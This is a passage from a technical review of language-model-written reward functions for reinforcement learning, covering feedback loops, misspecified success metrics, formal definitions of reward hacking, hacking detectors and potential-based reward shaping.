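The test is weak. With Opus on KeyCorridor, revisions helped in four of the ten pairs and changed nothing in the other six, yet the p-value is 0.125 before any correction. If revisions had no effect, each of the four differences would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so all four would have the same sign one time in eight.

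Another test compared the loop with a small population search that used the same model, number of calls and number of episodes. Haiku wrote two programs, the system probed both, and Haiku then wrote two revisions of the better one using only the numbers from the probes. The system then probed the revisions, and the best program went on to full training. The population search scored higher than the loop with warnings on both DoorKey (98.4% vs. 94.6%) and KeyCorridor (61.7% vs. 46.5%), but neither difference is statistically clear.

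The population search also uses feedback, so this result is evidence against the warnings, not against feedback in general. The search's advantage, if real, may come from keeping the best program. In the original loop, a bad final revision replaces a good earlier one, which could explain why Haiku's revisions lowered the average on KeyCorridor. No published test on these tasks has compared revisions with several independent attempts from the improved prompt. For Haiku on DoorKey, the earlier calculation suggests that at least one of two such attempts would succeed about 96% of the time, slightly more often than one attempt with revisions.

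### A false alarm in every round

The feedback was wrong on the MuJoCo running and hopping tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper. These tasks have no definition of success, so the program always recorded a success rate of zero. The average reward was far above 0.5 (around 2,000 on HalfCheetah), so every probe triggered the warning about possible reward hacking. Haiku received this warning in each round and responded by removing reward terms that had been helping the agent.

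Wang, Tang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that compares the average return in the two halves of the probe. It gives a warning if the return has fallen by more than 10% or has hardly changed. This ended the false alarms but brought no clear improvement:

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 1,864 | 453 |
| One generated reward | 2,190 | 485 |
| Revisions with false alarms | 2,040 | 525 |
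| Revisions with the new rule | 2,215 | 472 |
| Standard reward, 1,600 episodes | not reported here | 882 |

The 882 comes from using the 600 probe episodes for ordinary training instead. The loop discards every probe agent and trains the final agent from scratch, so that agent learns from only 1,000 episodes. Hopper agents are still far from fully trained at this stage. The TD3 agents in the LESR experiments averaged over 3,000 on the same robot, though with a different algorithm and many more steps. With so little training, the extra episodes raised the score more than any of the new rewards did.

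Revising the reward had mixed results on the two tasks in which a robot arm reaches for a target. On one, a single generated reward was best, with 77.0% success against 73.7% for revised rewards. On the other, revisions raised success from 7.5% to 12.8%.

### How much depends on the reward program

The contrast between DoorKey and Hopper suggests asking how much of the variation in results comes from the reward program in the first place. If $J$ is an agent's final performance and $f$ the reward program, the variance of $J$ splits into two parts:

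$$\mathrm{Var}(J) = \mathrm{Var}_f\big(\mathbb{E}[J \mid f]\big) + \mathbb{E}_f\big[\mathrm{Var}(J \mid f)\big]$$

The first part measures how much the average result differs between programs, and the second measures how much results vary among agents trained with the same program. To estimate both, Wang, Tang and colleagues trained an agent with every combination of five generated programs and five training seeds on each of four tasks.

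| Task | Due to the program | Due to the training seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper | 7% | 30% | 63% |

The remainder includes cases where a program works with one seed but not another. With only five programs, the estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the program's share is 66% to 100% on DoorKey and 0% to 63% on Hopper.

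The program's share determines how much a search can gain by choosing the best score. If scores follow a bell curve, the winner's expected real advantage is its apparent advantage multiplied by this share. On Hopper, the best of 18 programs would appear 1.8 standard deviations better than average but would really be only about 0.13 better. At a share of 96%, nearly all of the advantage would be real, though this is only a rough guide for DoorKey, where success rates are too close to all or nothing to follow a bell curve. Where the share is low, a search needs several training runs per program to rank them reliably.

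Wang, Tang and colleagues conclude that refinement should help most where the program's share is high. This follows for selection but only partly for feedback. If every first attempt is equally bad, the program's share is zero and selection can't help, but good feedback could still lead the model to a better kind of program. The two hardest gridworlds may have been cases like this, though revisions didn't help there. And if a third of the programs already work, a high share is as good a reason to generate more programs as it is to revise existing ones.

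### Feedback from successes and failures

Other methods give the model more than a few numbers and a warning. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CARD, one of the baselines in the EvoNav experiments. After training an agent, CARD reports how the return, the success rate and each part of the reward changed over time, much as Eureka does. It also selects the episodes with the highest and lowest returns and lists their rewards and states at regular intervals, which shows the model what the agent was doing when it earned each part of the reward.

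CARD also tests each revision before spending a training run on it. The system takes recorded episodes from earlier training, some successful and some not, and recalculates their rewards with the new program. For an episode $\tau$ of length $|\tau|$, it computes

$$\frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)$$

The revision passes if successful episodes score higher than failed ones in at least about 80% of cases. Otherwise, the system skips training and sends the model the result and details of two episodes.

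This test can reject some bad rewards with little computation, but it lets others through. Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 at every step, and an episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a success after 50 steps scores 0.79 and a failure after 200 steps scores 0.43, so the program passes. Yet an agent trained with it would collect more reward by not succeeding. Dividing by the length was meant to stop long failures from scoring too well, but combined with the discount it gives short episodes higher scores even when the reward contains no information.

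Sun and colleagues tested CARD on 12 robot-arm tasks, using one initial program and two revisions. It matched or beat Eureka, Text2Reward and Language to Rewards on all 12 tasks, and roughly matched or beat expert-written rewards on 10. Eureka used 96 calls to GPT-4 per task, while CARD used three calls and about a fiftieth as much text.

This is good evidence that a search on these tasks doesn't need 96 programs. It is weaker evidence that feedback helps, because the main experiments don't include a version with three independent attempts. Removing any of the three kinds of feedback lowered performance on three tasks, which suggests that the content of the feedback mattered. On a task with a door to unlock, the first revision had no effect. The model then learned that successful episodes should score higher than failed ones, and its next revision added a large reward for success, after which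 the success rate rose sharply.

More revision did not always help. Sun and colleagues tried a third round on nine tasks. It clearly helped on two of the harder ones, but performance fell considerably on two others. They suspect that further changes damaged a reward that already worked. A search that keeps its best program would avoid this loss.

### Generic advice and full histories

*PCGRLLM* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the content of feedback matters by replacing it with advice unrelated to the results. Its agents designed levels for a simple dungeon game. GPT-4o wrote their rewards from short stories, such as one in which the player must fetch a key to reach a treasure, and a level scored well if it matched the story. In the normal version, GPT-4o examined the finished levels and described one problem to fix. A second version gave only general advice, such as adjusting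 minor parameters, and a third gave no feedback. Each version ran for six rounds with five seeds.

| Feedback | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.380 | 0.287 |
| General advice | 0.301 | 0.398 |
| Specific problems | 0.009 | 0.427 |

Baek and colleagues conclude that specific feedback plays a critical role, but their experiment is too small to show that the content of the feedback mattered. The version with specific feedback improved greatly over the six rounds and had the highest final score, but general advice did almost as well. The final scores differ by at most 0.14, while the round 1 scores differ by as much as 0.37, presumably by chance, since no version had received feedback before then.

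The same study found that feedback can make results worse when the search uses unreliable scores. Adding feedback raised performance when a fixed rule rated the levels, but when GPT-4o rated them, feedback lowered performance with both search methods tested.

Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, instead gave the language model a folder containing every earlier program, its score, its training curves and any error messages. In their system, ARBO, the model works as an agent that decides what to read, keeps notes and writes the next programs. Most earlier methods discard nearly all of this record. In a tree search over seven two-handed robot tasks, 77% of the 684 programs neither improved the best score nor appeared in a later prompt.

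On ten such tasks, with the same language model and 128 programs per method, ARBO's best rewards averaged 92% success, compared with 79% for Eureka and between 64% and 74% for four other automatic methods. However, ARBO's agent read and wrote about 27 times as much text per program as Eureka did. The scores are also the best found during a search with a single training seed, so they all include some luck.

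Li and colleagues then removed parts of the system on one task from each of four areas. On every task, removing the record of past results hurt more than removing the agent's notes. In traffic control, where the agent gets a useful signal at every step, it made no difference whether the search kept refining its best program or started afresh each round. On a power grid, where success is rare, a version that only refined its best program, without the instruction to start afresh from time to time, lost most of the gain. So did an ordinary coding agent without the framework.

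How the model uses the results may also matter. When Liu and colleagues removed MLREF's separate step for analysing results but still gave the model the raw training data, average performance on three tasks fell by about half. Giving the model raw numbers had also worked poorly in the DoorKey and KeyCorridor experiments. These findings suggest that the model should diagnose the results before it writes new code.

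Evidence from other fields is just as mixed. *Dynamic Adaptation of the LLM Context for Generating Routines with Coupled Semantics* (2026) found that removing structured feedback lowered results by 11% to 31% on four programming problems, more than removing any other part. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) detected no advantage of repeated detailed feedback over a single call to the model on laboratory data. The difference in its main measure was −0.011, with a 95% interval from −0.028 to 0.007, which makes a large benefit unlikely.

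The easiest way to improve a reward is to write a better first prompt that fully describes the interface and lists known mistakes. If some first attempts then succeed, a few more attempts and a reliable way to choose between them may be enough. Feedback helps most when nearly all attempts fail and the results show why.

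## When the measure of success is itself wrong

Nearly every search described so far keeps the program whose agent scores best on the success metric. The designer's description of the task goes into the prompt but isn't used to choose the winner, so in practice the metric defines the task. If the metric leaves something out, a better search will find programs whose agents exploit the omission more thoroughly.

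### How an omission survives the search

For Eureka's humanoid, the metric is the distance gained at each step. It ignores posture, energy use and the load on the joints. Suppose the designer also wants the robot to last, and so cares about joint strain. With invented numbers, the omission would pass through the loop like this:

1. GPT-4 writes two programs. Program A rewards speed. Program B also rewards speed but subtracts a penalty whenever a joint presses against its limit.
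2. A's agent runs at 6 metres per second and has joints at their limits 40% of the time. B's agent runs at 5.5 metres per second, with joints at their limits 5% of the time.
3. The metric ranks A first. Eureka carries only the best program into the next round, so the penalty disappears along with B.
4. The summary of A's training shows a speed component that rises steadily and a metric that rises with it. It has no line about joints, because neither A nor the metric measures them.
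5. GPT-4 concludes that the speed term is working and builds the next 16 programs around it.

A later program may include the penalty again. If the penalty changes the robot's behaviour, it slows the robot down and the program loses again. If it is too weak to change anything, its value stays nearly constant during training, and GPT-4 may drop it for that reason. The penalty is likely to last only if it makes the robot faster.

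### Comments from someone watching

Ma and colleagues tried replacing the automatic summary with written comments. In each round, GPT-4 wrote one reward program for a humanoid robot, and a person described what was wrong with the result. The first program rewarded forward speed and penalized effort, joints at their limits and falling. It produced something like a forward squat jump. After a comment asking for running, the second program produced a "duck walk", with alternating legs and a very low torso. The third made the robot hop on one foot. All three gaits move the robot forward, so distance alone doesn't distinguish them from running.

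The code helps explain the odd gaits. The reward term for "alternating leg movements" is the difference between two joint angles at a single moment, so the robot can earn it by holding a fixed pose. The angles are those of the first two joints in the robot's list, which are both in the waist in the MuJoCo version of the humanoid. The penalty for having both feet off the ground uses the forces at the same two joints, not the foot sensors, which are 21 entries further on. The code also sums this penalty across all the robots training in parallel, so each robot gets the same deduction regardless of what its own feet are doing.

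Twenty students who had not worked on the project then watched two videos in random order, one showing the agent trained with comments and the other showing the best agent from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the agent trained with comments, although it ran a bit slower and the speed metric would have ranked it lower. This is good evidence that the metric missed something people care about, but with only two agents compared, it is weak evidence of how reliably comments help.

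Ma and colleagues kept the comments colloquial so that people without expertise could give them. But the writer of the fourth comment pointed out that GPT-4 had dropped the earlier penalty for a low torso, which someone could learn only by reading the code. In the Text2Reward experiments, too, the researchers themselves wrote the comments that improved the cube-stacking reward.

Comments on a video can only address problems visible in it. A squat jump is obvious, but a joint pressing against its limit may not be, so detecting joint strain requires a measurement.

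### A second metric kept out of the search

The best-known example of a misleading score comes from a boat-racing game. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners. The designers wanted it to finish the race quickly. DeepMind (2020) explains that the agent was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the track, so it got more reward by going in circles and hitting the same blocks repeatedly. According to a Manhattan Institute article, the agent looped around a lagoon with three targets. The article quotes the OpenAI researchers as saying that the boat kept catching fire and crashing, yet scored more than it could have by completing the course normally.

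A search like Eureka's could have repaired this reward if its metric had been finishing time. With the game's own score as the metric, it would have kept the reward that made the boat circle and looked for others that taught an agent to circle faster. In either case, also tracking the share of races that the boat finished would have revealed the problem.

A second metric works as an independent check only if the search neither selects programs by it nor reports it to the language model. Otherwise the search optimises it too, and programs can win by luck or through flaws in the second metric as well. For the humanoid, a designer could decide before the search to measure joint load and falls, then compare the final agent with one trained on a hand-written reward. This check adds little computation because it needs no additional search, but it can reveal only problems that somebody thought to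 measure.

Reporting a second metric to the model does not guarantee that the search will keep that metric from getting worse. EvoNav, for example, told the model how long the robots spent in pedestrians' paths, but that time still increased.

### Stronger agents find more of the gaps

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, a COVID response, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of different sizes on each flawed reward and measured the true reward separately. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. Sorted by the type of error, the results were:

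| Error | Example | Cases where the true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| wrong weight | too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| wrong quantity | average speed instead of commuting time | 3 of 4 |
| too narrow a measurement | speed only near the merging point | 1 of 1 |

In these nine cases, measuring the wrong thing did more damage than weighting the right things badly, though nine cases are too few to establish a general rule. The metric that ignores joint strain resembles the study's COVID reward, which left out the political damage from restrictions and was classed as a wrong quantity.

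In four of the five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly as the networks grew. In the traffic task, small networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slightly slowed the traffic behind it. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp permanently. This raised average speed, because most cars no longer had to brake, but it also sharply increased average commuting time, because the stopped car never arrived.

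Searches that judge candidates by short training runs can miss this problem, because an agent may behave well throughout the test and discover the exploit only in the longer final run. On Riverraid, one flawed reward and the true reward rose together at first, but further training on the flawed reward lowered the true one.

Better inputs can have a similar effect. When Pan and colleagues increased the testing rate in the COVID task, the agent had more accurate information about infections. Its flawed reward stayed about the same, and its true reward tended to fall slightly. This result comes from one task, but it is relevant to LESR and LIMEN because they improve the agent's inputs and its reward at the same time. If the metric is wrong, a good state feature may help the agent exploit it.

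### How accurate a metric would have to be

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a simplified reward. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that the functions rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards.

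Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the metric counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the metric while being worse for the owner. If the metric counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though the owner would prefer the latter.

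Even the first metric is unsafe if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing averages 0.6 on both the metric and the owner's measure. One that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the metric and 1 on the owner's measure, so the metric ranks the worse robot higher. Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

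By this standard, almost every practical metric is hackable. But Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict, and note that a hackable reward does not necessarily lead to hacking. They also prove that for a finite set of policies, a metric can differ from the true reward without ever ranking two policies in the opposite order.

The finite case matters here because these searches compare a limited number of trained agents. LESR, for example, ranks only 18, so its metric has to rank those sensibly, not every possible policy. A designer can partly check this by watching a few high-scoring and low-scoring agents, ranking them independently, and comparing that ranking with the metric's.

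### A correlation that optimisation destroys

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a less demanding definition, based on a *base policy* such as ordinary human driving. A *proxy* is a reward that stands in for the true one, and it counts as reasonable if the two rewards correlate over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy.

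A hopping robot shows how a proxy can meet the first condition and still be hackable. Suppose the designer wants it to travel as far as possible in 10 seconds, but the metric is its average speed until it falls. In this invented example, the robot is stable up to 2 metres per second:

| Speed (m/s) | Falls after | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | does not fall | 5 |
| 1.0 | does not fall | 10 |
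| 1.5 | does not fall | 15 |
| 2.0 | does not fall | 20 |
| 2.5 | 4 s | 10 |
| 3.0 | 2 s | 6 |
| 3.5 | 1 s | 3.5 |

An early agent hops at the first four speeds in the table. Across its episodes, speed and distance have a correlation of exactly 1, and it covers 12.5 metres on average. Training for speed then moves the agent to the last three speeds, where the correlation is −0.99. The metric is hackable, since the agent covers only 3.5 metres at the highest speed.

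The Lipschitz constant is even less useful as a warning. The steepest slope between speed and distance is 10 for the early agent and 8 for the fast one. The constant does not depend on the sign of the slope, so the feature looks slightly smoother after its relationship with the goal has reversed.

LESR's feedback has the same weakness, because it computes its constants from the states the current agent visits. It also compares features with the environment reward, not with the designer's goal. If the environment reward is wrong, a feature that closely follows the error can get a good rating. Correlation-based methods such as MLREF depend on their performance measure in the same way.

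Checking the correlation again after training may not help either. Pan and colleagues measured it over 30 episodes, early in training and again for the agent with the highest flawed reward. It was lower for the trained agents but usually still clearly positive, even where hacking had occurred. A positive correlation means that an agent's higher-scoring episodes tend to be its better ones, but all of them can still be worse than an earlier agent's.

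### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to penalise the agent for moving too far from the base policy. Their theorem gives a lower limit on the true improvement:

$$\frac{\Delta J}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta \tilde J}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\Delta J$ and $\Delta\tilde J$ are the gains in true reward and proxy reward over the base policy, $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, and $r$ is their correlation. The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how differently the new and base policies distribute their time over states and actions. If $r$ is 0.8, the proxy gain is one standard deviation and $\chi^2$ is 1, the true reward must improve by at least half a standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 4 and the other values stay the same, the lower bound is negative, so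 the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. The theorem doesn't cover the fast hopper, because the early agent never hopped at those speeds.

The table shows the median true reward in their five test environments. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
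| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every environment, training on the proxy alone produced a policy far worse than the base policy, and adding the penalty made it better than the base policy. However, these results use the best penalty strength for each environment, which can't be identified without the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition and proves that its repaired rewards are not hackable in this sense. This guarantees only that the agent will do at least as well as the reference policy.

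In a reward search, an agent trained on a hand-written reward could serve as the base policy. The penalty would then also discourage unfamiliar behaviour that the designer might want, such as the pen spinning in Eureka's demonstration.

### Automatic detection

Pan and colleagues also tested detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a trusted policy, so they don't need the true reward. None of the three main versions was best on all five tasks, and each scored below 60% on at least one, where random guessing would score 50%.

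In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) combined six detectors and tested them on 15 environments, including Atari games and MuJoCo robots. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found hacking in 21.3%. The combined detector caught 81.7% of the hacking episodes (its recall), and 78.4% of its alarms were correct (its precision). If these rates held across all the labelled episodes, the detector would raise about 375 correct alarms and 103 false ones, and miss 84 cases.

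Precision would be much lower if hacking were rare. If hacking occurred in 2% of episodes and the false alarm rate among normal episodes stayed the same, only about one alarm in five would be correct. The article also gives two values, 0.808 and 0.863, for the same overall measure of accuracy, so its figures deserve some caution.

A more basic limitation is that two of the detectors need the true reward. One flags episodes with an unusual ratio of flawed to true reward, and the other flags a falling correlation between the two. The categories of hacking they target account for 71% of the hacking that the experts found. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires a well-defined true objective. For the MuJoCo robots, they used energy efficiency as that objective, after five specialists had agreed on objectives over several rounds of discussion.

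The success metric is the best available stand-in for the true reward in a search like Eureka's. Detectors can therefore show that an agent is exploiting the generated reward, but not that the metric is wrong. They might well have caught the DoorKey agent that walked in circles for reward, since it seldom finished the task. They could have missed the duck-walking humanoid, because it could have scored well on both the generated reward and the success metric.

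Wang, Tang and colleagues used a reward-hacking warning that also compares the generated reward with the success rate. They describe it as a heuristic, not proof of hacking.

In one controlled experiment by Shihab and colleagues, spanning 600 training runs, more complex rewards led to somewhat more hacking, while rewards closer to the true objective led to much less. They did not test rewards written by language models, but the result suggests that a search that keeps adding terms may create new gaps between the reward and the true objective even as it closes others.

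### Letting the language model write the metric

Some tasks have no ready-made metric. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, ask the language model to write that program too. Their system, LEARN-Opt, receives a description of the robot and a one-sentence goal. It works as follows:

1. The model lists what each entry of the state and the action means.
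2. It writes eight reward programs, and the system trains an agent with each.
3. In a separate conversation, the model proposes a way to measure success, then writes code to compute it and rank the agents. It does this three times, which produces three "analyzers".
4. The analyzers vote for the best reward program, and the model writes new versions of the winner. The search has five rounds of refinement.

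Cardenoso and Caarls ran the whole search ten times on each of five tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1 nano. They judged the results with their own metrics, which Eureka used during its search but LEARN-Opt did not. For LEARN-Opt, these metrics are therefore the kind of independent check described above. The table shows results on four random seeds that the searches had not used. Lower is better for the first two tasks.

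| Task and measure | Default reward | Eureka, average | LEARN-Opt, average | LEARN-Opt with human metric, average | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on cart, squared angle × 1,000 | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 6.88 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter, distance to target | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Ant, speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.01 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 4.53 | 5.42 |
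| Drawer, share of time open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.52 |

On average, LEARN-Opt and Eureka both did worse than the simulator's default reward on every task. The best of the ten LEARN-Opt runs beat the default on four tasks, and Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that the method matches or exceeds Eureka without a human-written metric. But they used the human-written metrics to find the best run. Someone without such a metric would not know which of the ten to keep, so the averages are a better guide.

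Giving LEARN-Opt the human metrics during the search greatly improved the average for the quadcopter and the ant. It made little difference for the humanoid and the drawer, and worsened the average for the pole task. So the model's own metrics seem to have been about as useful as the human ones on some tasks.

However, success at these tasks is easy to measure. The description of the pole task defines "upright" as a pole angle of zero, which is almost exactly the human metric. For the ant and the humanoid, the goal is to run forward as fast as possible, so a metric faithful to that goal would again leave out joint strain.

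The reward and the metric may also share a mistake. Both depend on the same description and list of state entries, and in the main experiments the same model wrote both programs. If the list mixes up two joints, the reward can train the wrong movement and the metric can give that movement a perfect score.

The official description of the DoorCloseOutward task mistakenly asks for the door to be opened instead of closed. In Eureka, the benchmark's scores at least conflicted with that description. If the model had written the metric from the same description, an agent that opened the door would have received a high score in every round.

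Voting helps only if the analyzers make different mistakes. If each is wrong 30% of the time independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong about 22% of the time. If they all misread the same sentence, the majority is wrong as often as a single analyzer.

Using a different model to write the metric might make shared mistakes less likely. Cardenoso and Caarls tried this with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, and that was the only combination of models that beat the default reward on the humanoid. But the judge was also a larger model from the same family, so independence may not explain the result. A simpler precaution is for a person to read the generated metric before training. It is usually a few lines of code, and someone who knows what the door should do would notice if it rewarded the opposite.

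## How an added reward can change the best behaviour

A generated reward can cause harm even when the success metric and the environment reward are both correct. The agent maximises the sum of the environment reward and the generated reward, and the behaviour that maximises this sum may not be the best for the task. A designer can identify much of this risk with simple arithmetic before training.

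### What 0.02 per step adds up to

The DoorKey agent that walked in circles in the experiments by Wang, Tang and colleagues received 0.02 for every step forward. With their discount factor of 0.99, an agent that walks forward forever collects

$$0.02 + 0.02\cdot 0.99 + 0.02\cdot 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{0.02}{1-0.99} = 2$$

The environment gives a reward of at most 1, and only at the goal. An agent that needs 30 steps to get there receives at most 0.74 for the goal after discounting and at most 0.52 in bonuses on the way, or 1.26 altogether. Walking in a circle is worth less than 2, because turns earn no bonus. The total is about 1 in the tightest circle, around four squares, where every other action is a turn, and it is closer to 2 on a longer circuit.

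It is quicker to compare the bonus with the cost of waiting. Postponing a reward of 1 by one step costs 0.01 at this discount, while the extra step forward earns 0.02, so the agent gains by putting off the goal again and again. A bonus $b$ that the agent can collect at every step has this effect whenever

$$b > (1-\gamma)\,R$$

where $R$ is the reward for finishing. With $\gamma = 0.999$, anything above 0.001 per step would be enough, so a program that is safe under one discount factor can fail under another.

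The DoorKey program that Haiku later repaired was almost exactly on this line. It gave a reward of 0.01 for every step the agent held the key while the door was closed, which is worth 1 if the agent never opens the door. Opening the door added 0.25, and reaching the goal another 20 steps away was worth at most 0.82 more, so doing the task was worth about as much as holding the key and never opening the door.

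Bonuses that the program gives only once are much safer. Wang, Tang and colleagues' interface gives the reward program a memory that lasts for one episode, so the program can record that it has already given the bonus for the key. One-time bonuses of 0.2 for the key and 0.25 for the door add at most 0.45 per episode, however long the agent walks. They can still change which route is best, for example by rewarding a detour to a key that the agent doesn't need.

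### Paying for progress and charging for its loss

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described a simulated cyclist that was supposed to ride to a goal but learned to ride in a loop, collecting the same shaping reward over and over. A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward. Their remedy starts with a function $\Phi(s)$, called a *potential*, that gives every state a number, such as how far the agent has got with the task. The added reward is then the discounted change in potential:

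$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Zhang and colleagues' progress reward has this form too. Over an episode of $T$ steps, almost everything cancels. The potential of each state along the way enters the sum once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it moves on, and the discount gives both the same weight. Only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

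If the potential of the final state is zero, or the episode never ends and the discount shrinks the first term to zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent can't influence its starting state, so the added reward gives every policy the same total and doesn't change their ranking.

The DoorKey bonuses of 0.2 and 0.25 can be turned into a potential like this, again with $\gamma = 0.99$:

| Stage | Potential | Added reward on reaching it | Added reward per step spent there |
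|---|---|---|---|
| no key | 0 | none | 0 |
| holding the key | 0.2 | 0.198 | −0.002 |
| door open | 0.45 | 0.2455 | −0.0045 |
| goal | 0 | −0.45 | the episode is over |

Dropping the key subtracts 0.2 from the reward, so the agent gains nothing by picking it up repeatedly. Holding the key subtracts 0.002 a step, and if the agent holds it forever, the discounted deductions add up to exactly the 0.198 it got for picking it up. The deduction at the goal cancels what the agent has already received, allowing for the discount, so it doesn't punish finishing. The agent still gets the environment reward.

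Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain the case without a discount, where the added rewards around any closed loop must sum to zero. With a discount, the sum can be slightly positive. Suppose the potential in a maze is minus the distance to the target. An agent that stands still at a distance of 10 receives an added reward of $0.99 \times (-10) + 10 = 0.1$ at every step, which comes to a discounted total of 10 over an endless episode. An agent that walks to the target also receives a discounted total of 10, so standing still brings no advantage.

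*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that the form is necessary, since any other added reward, except one that only rescales the original reward, can change the best policy in some environment. A reward of another form may still be harmless in a particular task, but someone has to show that it is.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The potential doesn't have to be accurate, but a bad one can slow learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose value estimates start at $\Phi(s)$ instead of zero. A good potential therefore speeds up learning, but if the potential is bad, the agent has to correct wrong initial estimates through experience. The proof covers agents that choose actions by comparing the actions' estimated values.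 A neural network whose training stops early may never finish correcting its estimates.

The shaping term must also use the agent's own discount factor. If a program uses the change $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ as the reward while the agent discounts at 0.99, the reward differs from the correct form by $0.01\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$ at every step. The agent then receives 1% of the potential as an ordinary reward, which is enough to bring back loops if the potential is large. LIMEN's pyramid reward has this error, since it gives 0.5 for each unit by which the distance shrinks. Its potential is minus half the distance, so the error adds only a tiny, harmless penalty for being far away.

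Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that potentials can change during training without changing the best policy, as long as the program subtracts the same potential when the agent leaves a state that it added when the agent arrived. They tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. In one version, each state got a new random potential between 0 and 50 at every visit. In another, the upper limit was the state's distance to the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. Over 100 repeats, the agents still learned the 41-step route, though more slowly than agents without shaping.

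This result is useful for methods that switch rewards partway through training, as RHyVE does. If both rewards were potential-based and the program handled the switching step correctly, the switch could not change the best policy.

The guarantee is weaker for a team of agents. Shaping doesn't change the *Nash equilibria*, the combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy, but it can change which equilibrium the team reaches. In a coordination game that Devlin and Kudenko tested, agents without shaping found the best combination less than 10% of the time, and even random potentials raised that share. Generated rewards for teams, such as LERO's, could also change which equilibrium the team reaches, for better or worse.

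### A language model's score as the potential

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) applies the idea to an agent that follows a language model's plan. The model breaks a task into subgoals, then rates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing the current one. The potential is this rating multiplied by a constant. Proposition 4.1 states that any bounded potential leaves the best policies unchanged, however wrong the ratings are. Rewards like Eureka's and Text2Reward's do not have this guarantee.

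They checked the proposition on a task with three states. Going forward leads from the first state to the second, then to the end, where the last move earns a reward of 1. The other action gives a reward of -0.1 and leads back to the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to go forward twice, for a return of 0.9. This policy remained the best under all four potentials they tried, including one with values 10 to 20 times the size of the reward.

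But the check also shows that the proposition leaves out the end state's potential in episodes that end. With a potential of 1 in every state, the shaped return should be $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$ if the end state's potential is counted as zero. The published value is 0.71 because the end state kept its potential of 1, which added $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The proof omits this last term because it vanishes in an endless episode, but this episode ends after two steps.

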